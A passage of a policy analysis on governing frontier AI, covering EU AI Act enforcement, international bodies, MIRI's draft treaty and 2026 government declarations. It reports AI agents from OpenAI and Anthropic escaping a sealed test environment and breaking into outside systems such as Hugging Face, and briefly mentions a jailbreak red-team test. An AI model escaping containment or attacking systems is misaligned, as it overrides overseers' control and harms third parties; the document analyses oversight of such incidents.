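OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in November that the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and she thought the labs themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes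 com IA* (ECO, 2026).

The case of the Austrian wiki raises doubts about whether the duty to report makes labs disclose even the incidents they know about. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, so it may still decide against formal proceedings.

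### Whether any lab behaved differently

The clearest effect so far is that labs have handed over information. The Commission says the Act forced them to, but its spokesman would not give details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. OpenAI also filed its incident report under a legal duty.

No lab is publicly known to have delayed, altered or withdrawn a model because of a Commission request. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, before the requests went out. Anthropic announced measures on 31 August, a week after the date Mätzler gives for the requests, but its models' break-ins, which it had disclosed a month earlier, are a likelier cause. In November the Commission was still asking both labs how they had corrected their practices, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* in Diário de Notícias.

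Labs may have done some of their testing and paperwork because of the Act, since they had two years to prepare for enforcement. It is hard to tell how much of this they would have done anyway, because Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks before the Act became law.

The Commission has used another law to change the conduct of a large American company. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can use their power. By mid-September Google had stopped favouring its own services in the search results concerned, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission has not yet put similar pressure on a lab under the AI Act.

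ENISA's tests are limited evidence of the Act's power because Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos before the Commission could demand it. The US government then restricted the model's distribution abroad, and ENISA needed months to get permission to test it, according to La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a lab for refusing access, but if American law forbids the lab to grant it, the fine would punish the lab for its government's decision.

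### Models that labs do not sell in Europe

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its power over a lab therefore depends on how much the lab wants European customers. The Commission could stop a lab from selling a model in the EU, but the lab could still train it in Texas and sell it in Japan.

The Act is even harder to apply to models that a lab uses only internally, such as one that an American lab uses to help design its next model instead of selling it. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and Article 2(6) excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research.

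The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An exemption covers purely internal uses that do not affect customers or people's rights, but it does not extend to models with systemic risk.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) concludes that the Act covers internal use unless a model's only purpose is scientific research, which Apollo distinguishes from research aimed at developing products. On this reading, a lab could not avoid the Act by saying that its model was only helping to design its next commercial model.

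Apollo still considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal use, and its four arguments for coverage all require some link to the EU, such as the lab using the system there or sending its output to staff in Dublin. A lab that kept both the model and its output in California would probably fall outside the Act. California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act on this point because it expressly covers risks from internal use.

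The Commission may learn about some models before their release. Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. But a company becomes a provider only if it places a model on the European market, so this rule too is of little use for a model the lab never intends to sell there.

The summer's break-ins have turned uncertainty about when the Act applies into a practical dispute. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say it does not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission says it can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

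The Act does cover "testing in real world conditions", as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out. That phrase fits the attack on Hugging Face awkwardly, because OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sealed environment. The Commission may have a better argument if the models involved were already on sale in Europe, because developers of such models have continuing duties to assess and reduce risks. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. If it fines a lab on that basis, the lab can ask the EU's courts to decide whether the Act applies.

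### Bodies that depend on consent

The four other main international bodies get their access to labs, if they have any, from companies or national governments.

| | Members | Access to labs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Council of Europe convention** | Open to the Council's 46 members and other states | None of its own | A method for assessing AI's effects on human rights |
| **Hiroshima process** | The G7 countries and the EU, with a wider group of supporting countries | Written answers from companies that volunteer | Published company reports |
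| **Network of national AI institutes** | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Whatever each institute can negotiate | Joint tests of models |
| **UN panel and dialogue** | 40 experts on the panel, with the dialogue open to all UN members | None of its own | An annual scientific report |

#### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU have signed it, but China has not. Signing does not bind a state to the convention's rules. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and by mid-2025 none had. Switzerland gave its officials until the end of 2026 to draft the laws it would need.

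The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also does not cover research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An attack that exposed people's private data might meet that condition, so the convention could apply to some accidents during testing, but only through the law of the lab's home country.

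Parties to the convention report their progress to a conference of all parties, which has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. A government that ratified the convention and then ignored a dangerous lab would face little more than criticism.

#### The Hiroshima process

In its code of conduct, the G7 asks developers to take 11 kinds of action, such as testing their models and reporting incidents. In February 2025 the OECD, an economic organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, launched a common questionnaire on how companies follow the code. It published the first 20 sets of answers that April, including those of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

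The companies answer the same questions, so outsiders can compare them more easily. But each company writes its own answers and the OECD does not audit them. For a government that already distrusts a lab, the lab's report is therefore little better than its website.

#### The network of national institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. At the meeting, governments and private funders announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. This research is useful but has little to do with constraining labs.

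The members' first joint test examined Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. Later exercises tested AI agents in several languages. These tests help institutes check whether they are measuring the same thing, which an inspectorate would need to establish before it could settle a dispute between governments.

Individual members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, such as AISI, still have the most useful access to frontier models. The network was founded without China, although China and the United States are the two countries that most need a common test. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

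#### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. China's support gives the panel a kind of political backing that the institutes' network lacks.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers only non-military uses of AI. Its reports are meant to inform policy without recommending any particular policy, and it cannot make a lab answer questions. The General Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. A yearly meeting could help governments agree on which risks are real, but a frontier lab can release several models between meetings.

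### Too slow, too few experts or too few powers

Benifei argues that the European Commission's AI Office has too few people for the risks it oversees. AFP puts the office's staff at about 125. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, puts it at 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety. Those 40 have to assess replies from the leading labs, prepare evaluations and investigate the summer's incidents.

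The European Commission can call on a panel of independent experts. Its *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They can vote by simple majority to alert the AI Office to a model they consider dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission can then request information, evaluate the model and demand changes.

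But there are few experts, and labs use them too. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, sits on the panel while Apollo assesses OpenAI's models. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a further selection process, but its rules would require it to take Apollo's work for OpenAI into account.

The EU has also been slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. If it opens proceedings in December over the Hugging Face attack, it will have taken five months to reach the first formal stage, which is long enough to train a frontier model. It will have had enforcement powers for most of that time. The emergency procedure could be much faster, but no one has tried it.

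Defenders of international bodies usually argue that governments have given them too little power. This is a good defence of the UN panel, the Hiroshima process and the institutes' network. The UN panel, for example, could not inspect a training run or delay a release even if it had twice as many experts.

A lack of legal power does not seem to be the EU's main problem. Britain's AISI, which cannot legally compel labs to cooperate, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days in November and published its findings within three weeks. The Commission can demand deeper access than AISI gets through negotiation, yet it was still asking labs basic questions about incidents from the summer. AISI has specialist staff and the labs' cooperation, but it could not have stopped OpenAI from releasing the model. The Commission could at least have kept it out of Europe.

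The Commission also has to consider how the US government would respond. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. An EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against them because Europe depends on American technology. Hiring more engineers would help the AI Office understand what the labs send it, but would do little to reduce that dependence.

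## Draft treaties: how they would reach a company and punish a breach

The European Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but no treaty in force lets an international body stop a lab from training one. In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published a draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft's fifteen articles would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI until it is safe to continue.

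Writing a full draft treaty is useful because the drafters have to decide who votes, who pays and how many days a government has to answer a complaint. The draft cannot show that governments would sign the treaty or that it would work. The drafters think the political will is missing, and they treat many of their numbers as guesses.

### What a company could no longer do

Most of the rules depend on how much computing a company uses.

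| What the company wants to do | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Train a model with up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Train a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and only with methods on an official list |
| Train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Not allowed, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
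| Train an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP | Not allowed |
| Run a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a declared data centre that inspectors monitor |
| Look for better ways to train general-purpose models, or design more efficient AI chips | Only under official monitoring, or not at all |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about one five-hundredth of the computing used in today's largest training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took three times the limit. The drafters set it low because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also restrict research, because better algorithms would weaken even this low limit. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

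OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra under these rules, but it could not train a larger successor or do much more training on Astra. Companies would still own their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger data centre and use it remotely. The draft gives governments 120 days to bring every cluster above the limit into declared sites, although according to its appendix the smallest clusters would probably take two years.

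Inspectors would also follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could cap yearly production to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

### Two governments in charge

That council would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any decision. A technical body would do the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing training runs and coordinating inspections. The council would appoint the body's director-general and could dismiss them. In an emergency the director-general could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

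Other countries would have much less say. They could suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the council members agreed on it. France or India would therefore join a treaty that the United States and China could rewrite without their consent. The drafters made the council small so that it could keep up with the technology, but they left room for more members.

The United States and China would also each run their own verification, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both, so neither would depend on the other's word or the director-general's.

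### One breach from detection to punishment

Suppose the treaty is in force and Congress has passed a law to carry it out. A company in Texas has a declared data centre with 20,000 H100-class chips, which it uses to run an old model for customers. Its managers secretly use 2,000 of the chips to train a better one.

If the chips reach 40% of their top speed, as in the earlier estimates, the run passes 10²² FLOP in about three and a half hours and is illegal from then on because nobody approved it. It reaches the absolute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after two weeks. Matching today's largest runs would take 20 years, so inspectors have time to act unless the company has also found much better algorithms.

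The case might then go like this:

1. On day 3, meters at the site pick up the regular rhythm of a training run. The technical body passes the readings to Washington and Beijing.
2. On day 4, China makes a formal complaint. The United States has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
3. On day 6, officials from the American agency that enforces the law demand the company's records, find the hidden run and shut it down.
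4. The United States reports the run to the technical body, and inspectors confirm that the chips have gone back to serving customers.
5. American prosecutors charge the managers, and an American court decides the penalty.

No international official punishes the company. The treaty mainly lets the Chinese government learn about the breach when the American government does and see that it has ended. China then has less reason to start a secret training run of its own.

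If the United States did nothing, the council could demand extra monitoring, require the country to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. The list does not mention deleting the illegal model, although a copy of its weights could outlast the chips that trained it.

The timetable is tight even when everyone cooperates. If the company used all 20,000 chips, it would pass the absolute limit in about 35 hours, before the United States had to acknowledge a complaint made on the first day. At that rate, the company would still need two years to match today's largest training runs.

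### Where the chain could break

The American agency in this example can act only because Congress gave it the power. Such laws can come well after the treaty itself: the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and Congress passed the law implementing it in 1998. A lab could train two or three frontier models in a gap that long.

The president might be able to fill part of the gap with existing powers. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* lists the Defense Production Act, export regulations and emergency economic powers among the more promising ones. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the Trump administration has already used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both. But export controls govern what a company shares with foreigners, including foreign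 staff in the United States, so they would not clearly stop a lab from training a model domestically with an all-American team.

The council's voting rule is a more serious weakness. An inspection of a suspicious undeclared site needs the council's consensus, and so does a finding that a party broke the treaty. The draft does not exclude the accused government from either vote, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

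A French lab would have no such protection. The United States and China could order an inspection over France's objection, and French officials would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours. The draft's strictest terms therefore apply to the countries whose labs matter least to the AI race.

Governments might also disagree about the evidence. The company in Texas could blame its power readings on faulty equipment, and American inspectors might believe it while Chinese inspectors did not. A council of two has no tie-breaking vote, and the draft provides no court or neutral panel to settle the facts.

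A treaty would be hardest to enforce against a government that protects a lab because it wants the lab's model, or that runs a secret project itself. The drafters think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. Even 100,000 could complete one of today's largest training runs in under five months. Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 chips or more, so a government would have to spread the chips over many smaller sites and connect them without anyone noticing. If it succeeded and a whistleblower then reported the project, the government could veto any inspection that followed.

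### From sanctions to force

If a government will not stop, the draft would let other countries act without the council. Any party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on the project, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

Force is meant to be a last resort, so except in emergencies, governments would first try trade restrictions, sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A government that used force would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It could not use the treaty to take territory or overthrow a government, and other parties would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards. But a finding of misuse needs consensus too, so the United States and China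 could each block one against themselves.

The legal basis is weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and a country outside the treaty would not have agreed to treat it as one.

One objection is that a treaty meant to prevent a disaster could start a war. The drafters reply that governments already use force when they feel threatened enough, and that written conditions for using it would deter cheating and make abuse less likely. Their examples are the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer virus that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025. In each case the target was much weaker than the United States, so these examples don't show that China or the United States could safely bomb a data centre in the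 other's territory. Between those two countries, sanctions and the threat of restarting the race are the only believable penalties.

### Countries that stay outside

Force and sanctions might matter more against a smaller country that refused to join. The drafters estimate that a pact between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would last a couple of years before the next country caught up. MIRI has since described how countries outside the pact could cause problems sooner. Researchers might move to those countries, and companies there could undercut companies bound by the rules. Companies in undecided countries would then lobby their governments not to join.

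MIRI's main reply is that non-members would run short of chips. If the United States, China and their allies stopped selling them chips and chipmaking machines, no other country could make state-of-the-art chips, and existing chips would wear out. Members could also ban imports of AI services from non-members. Countries that joined would get access to shared computing, and poorer members would get help paying for monitoring.

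The treaty would require each member to punish its citizens for funding, teaching or supervising banned research anywhere in the world. MIRI also wants to pay former AI researchers to do safer work. One precedent is a centre that opened in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

MIRI also cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how to deal with governments that defy such rules, but North Korea built its bomb despite severe sanctions, and Iran enriched uranium close to weapons grade despite repeated sabotage. Chips may be easier to withhold than nuclear technology, since so few companies can make them.

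### The price of a powerful treaty

A country that could leave the treaty and quickly overtake the others would not need to cheat. The draft requires a departing country to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, but a government determined to race might ignore both requirements. With a million H100-class chips from its existing data centres, it could complete one of today's largest training runs in about two weeks. The drafters considered destroying the world's AI chips, which might stretch the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more, but kept them so that people could go on using today's AI. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres, but left them out of the treaty text.

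Keeping the chips is also meant to answer the complaint that a ban would sacrifice the benefits of AI. Doctors, programmers and businesses could use existing models, and developers could still build specialised ones. That would preserve much of what AI offers now, but it would not replace the discoveries a more capable general model might make. The draft contains no estimate of their value.

The drafters accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. They think a lead of about six months is worth little if the first superintelligence could kill everyone. American labs would keep their better existing models, but they could no longer use their larger stock of chips to build better ones. An official who expects the winner of the race to gain lasting military superiority would see this as an enormous concession. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*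 finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute, and the draft would require them to do so for decades.

Critics may also fear what governments would do with lists of researchers and control over every large data centre. The drafters answer that the present course is more dangerous, because superintelligence could put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This reply should persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is far off would see governments gaining surveillance powers now to guard against a remote danger. The drafters suggest narrow powers, shared control and openness as safeguards, but a government that already represses its critics would be unlikely to apply them at home.

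The treaty body could fall under the control of those it is supposed to restrain. Two governments would choose its director-general, pay for it and approve its rules. Labs that already own frontier models might lobby to keep the ban after the danger had passed, because it would stop newcomers from building better ones. Officials who decide which training methods are allowed could favour some companies over others. The United States or China could veto such a decision, but would have little reason to if it favoured both countries' labs over everyone else's.

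A bigger agency would not remove this problem. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* revives a proposal from the early nuclear age for a single international monopoly. Monitoring would not need to be as intrusive as under a treaty between rivals, but countries might lose some sovereignty. Finke similarly warns that a joint global AI project could become powerful relative to any single member.

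### When the limits should end

The MIRI draft has no end date. MIRI suggests lifting the restrictions after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work, but the draft contains no such test. In practice, the limits would stay until both the United States and China wanted to raise them.

Finke looked at eight earlier cases, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the ozone agreements, and found that none specified an achievement that would end the treaty. Their exit provisions mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early. He therefore compares seven ways to decide when to relax a limit on training. He judges each, in order of importance, by how accurately it tracks whether AI has become safer, how much control it leaves governments, how easy it is to verify and whether it has worked before.

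| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
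| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | – | – | High | Medium |

These ratings are Finke's own judgments, but they show why the choice is difficult. A fixed date is simple, but labs that expected the limit to expire could spend the last year preparing to race. Anyone who wanted to keep the ban could manipulate an incident count by causing an incident. A few years without incidents under a ban would also be weak evidence about the models labs would build after it.

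Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing a treaty's limits, and the hardest to define. In one test that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

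Finke would set the limit immediately and use the next five years to work out when to relax it. A new organisation would propose conditions for doing so, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These conditions would need the parties' agreement. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke would remove this right to leave if every country able to build frontier AI had joined.

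Finke's plan favours governments that want to race, because any one of them can end the treaty by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing an extension. MIRI's favours those that want to keep the limits, since a single council member can hold them in place indefinitely, even if nearly everyone else thinks AI has become safe. Governments might sign Finke's version more readily because they could end it later, but MIRI's gives better protection if the safety problems take longer than five or seven years to solve.

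### Treaties that ask for less

MIRI describes a gradual route to its treaty. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, hotlines and research on verification. Next they would tell each other about their data centres and give notice of large training runs. They would adopt binding limits and invite others to join only after testing inspections. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against starting with smaller steps because the situation is already out of hand. Gradual adoption would give governments time to build trust, but the labs would keep building better models throughout the early stages.

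Other proposals would regulate frontier training without banning it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would require audits of every model above a compute threshold and of the lab's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The members of today's network have no such power, so each country would still need a law that made its labs obey.

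In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes starting from those national laws. Governments would require risk assessments, approval before training or release, and reports on how data centres use their chips. An international agency would check that the rules matched and that governments applied them. A separate agreement would control the spread of advanced chips.

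A plan in Lawfare also uses chips as leverage. Member countries would regulate their own labs, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that might otherwise miss out, and deny chips and cloud computing to governments that did not comply. This penalty would not require a vote on using force. The threat works best against countries that import their chips, and less well against China, which makes its own.

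Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has suggested the lightest kind of treaty, a framework convention, which would set principles and create institutions that could agree on detailed rules later. He told the UN in September that it was too late to call for a halt, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. The lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) also want urgent international legal work in response to the labs' warnings, as they argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*. A framework convention might attract many signatures, but it would not affect labs until governments added binding rules.

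### What could work without the United States or China

Most of these designs lose much of their force if the two leading countries stay out.

| Design | What a lab could face | Effect on competitive pressure without the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| **MIRI's draft** | A ban on large training runs | Almost none, because most frontier labs would be outside it |
| **Audits by national institutes** | A pause in development | Some relief between labs in member countries, which would fall further behind the leaders |
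| **Chip agreements** | Loss of chips and cloud computing | Little, unless the countries that supply the chip industry acted against both powers |
| **Framework convention** | Nothing at first | None |
| **Conditional market access** | No sales in member countries before passing tests | Less reason to rush a release in those countries |

Conditional market access is the most practical of these for middle powers, countries with large economies but few or no frontier labs. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that proposes it. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would require any company that wanted to sell to them to undergo tests before release and independent audits. They would also share laboratories and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them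 to agree on a common programme before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

This would extend what the EU already does to a much larger market. It would not need US or Chinese approval, and if a lab breached the rules, each country would bar the model from its market under its own law. A lab could ignore one small country, but losing access to India, Japan and the EU together would be expensive.

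Suppose a lab could earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model three months before its rivals, with 40% of that coming from the coalition's customers. If no lab could sell to those customers without passing the same tests, an early release elsewhere would earn an extra $6 billion, so the lab would still have a reason to hurry, but a smaller one. It could also keep training, use the model internally and sell it at home. The rule would reduce the pressure to skip tests before a release much more than the pressure to build the next model first.

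Open-weight models would further weaken a coalition's ban on untested models. The coalition could forbid businesses and cloud companies to offer such a model, but it could not stop people from downloading one. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion piece in The Indian Express, points out that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. It concludes that inspections of the most capable systems cannot succeed without China.

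A few middle powers could slow training itself. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. Together they could restrict new supplies to both American and Chinese labs. But they could not take back the chips already in data centres, and China would speed up its own production. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military support, so cutting off American companies would be a huge risk for them.

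## What governments have offered and refused

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a treaty that would limit its own labs, but both governments talked about AI safety several times in 2026, as did dozens of others. Their official texts give some idea of what states might accept, as long as readers separate statements of what a government favours from commitments, which are promises specific enough for others to notice when the government breaks them.

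### A call from countries with few frontier labs

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal during the UN General Assembly in New York. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 signatories: the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers of 20 countries. The Dutch government published the call a day later, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries rather than 20.

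The signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluations by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
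3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is generous, because the signatories agreed only to explore the idea. The Hindustan Times points out that their call creates no agency or testing regime and does not define the thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the signatories also did not ask anyone to slow down.

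The first request is odd because companies cannot make testing mandatory for their rivals, but governments can. The signatories could have promised to require tests in their own markets, as the EU already does for the most powerful models.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The best-known frontier labs are all in countries that did not sign, so the signatories would mostly be restricting companies based in other countries. Their support is therefore weak evidence that a country with a leading lab would accept the same rules. The Netherlands and Germany have unusual leverage over the supply of chipmaking machines, but the call does not mention chips.

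Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, disagrees with the leaders' approach. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and ordinary laws against hacking. He expects prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions to quickly end the labs' irresponsible behaviour. Enforcing existing law is a good response to the summer's break-ins, which took place within reach of American and European courts, but it would not constrain a Chinese lab with no business in either place.

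### What the Paris signatories promised

France stayed out of the September call but hosted a meeting on 9 November at which governments and companies adopted the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the first signatories as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies. Unusually, governments and companies jointly admit in the text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), that "No actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization" can manage all the risks alone.

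The promises are more specific than those made in September. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the signatories will build a common framework for evaluating models and publish all but the sensitive results in a public repository. Developers will let qualified independent experts examine their models and set up ways to interrupt the models. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm across borders. The signatories will also study whether to create a new mechanism for sharing information about incidents.

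Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a public repository exists. But the most important results, such as how well a model can attack a power grid, are the most likely to be left out of it. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The signatories set no shared limit on risk, so a lab could test its model, publish a worrying result and release the model anyway.

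The leaders of Britain and Japan attended, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but none of the three countries was among the first to sign. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured more exchanges on assessing risk but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he also argued companies should have to agree to its principles before entering a market. That would penalize companies that refused, but each government would have to pass a law to impose the penalty.

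### Appeals at the United Nations

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The briefing created no duties for anyone. The Council can order every UN member to act, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

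The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went further on 23 November at a summit in Barbados. He asked governments to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what he wants in it:

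- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for every country to put these into practice

Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* says Guterres wants compatible national approaches rather than one set of rules for the whole world. It calls the summit's closing declaration a political appeal. The declaration proposes a fund of about $3 billion to help poorer countries but names no donors. Nobody has produced evidence that Washington or Beijing promised anything.

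The framework might help smaller countries more than it constrains the labs. Rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while poor countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wants a lab to pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and she wants the power to switch off any AI that her country buys. A large buyer could write these terms into a contract today, but Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little bargaining power unless others insist on the same terms.

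Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to turn the appeal into negotiations.

### What the United States refuses and what it offers

At the General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. He repeated the point in November at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. But VOA, the American government's broadcaster, quotes him as saying that AI has "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

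His government has nevertheless restricted a frontier lab when it saw a threat to national security. In June it barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. G7 leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use American models to improve their cyberdefences, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could shut it off at any moment.

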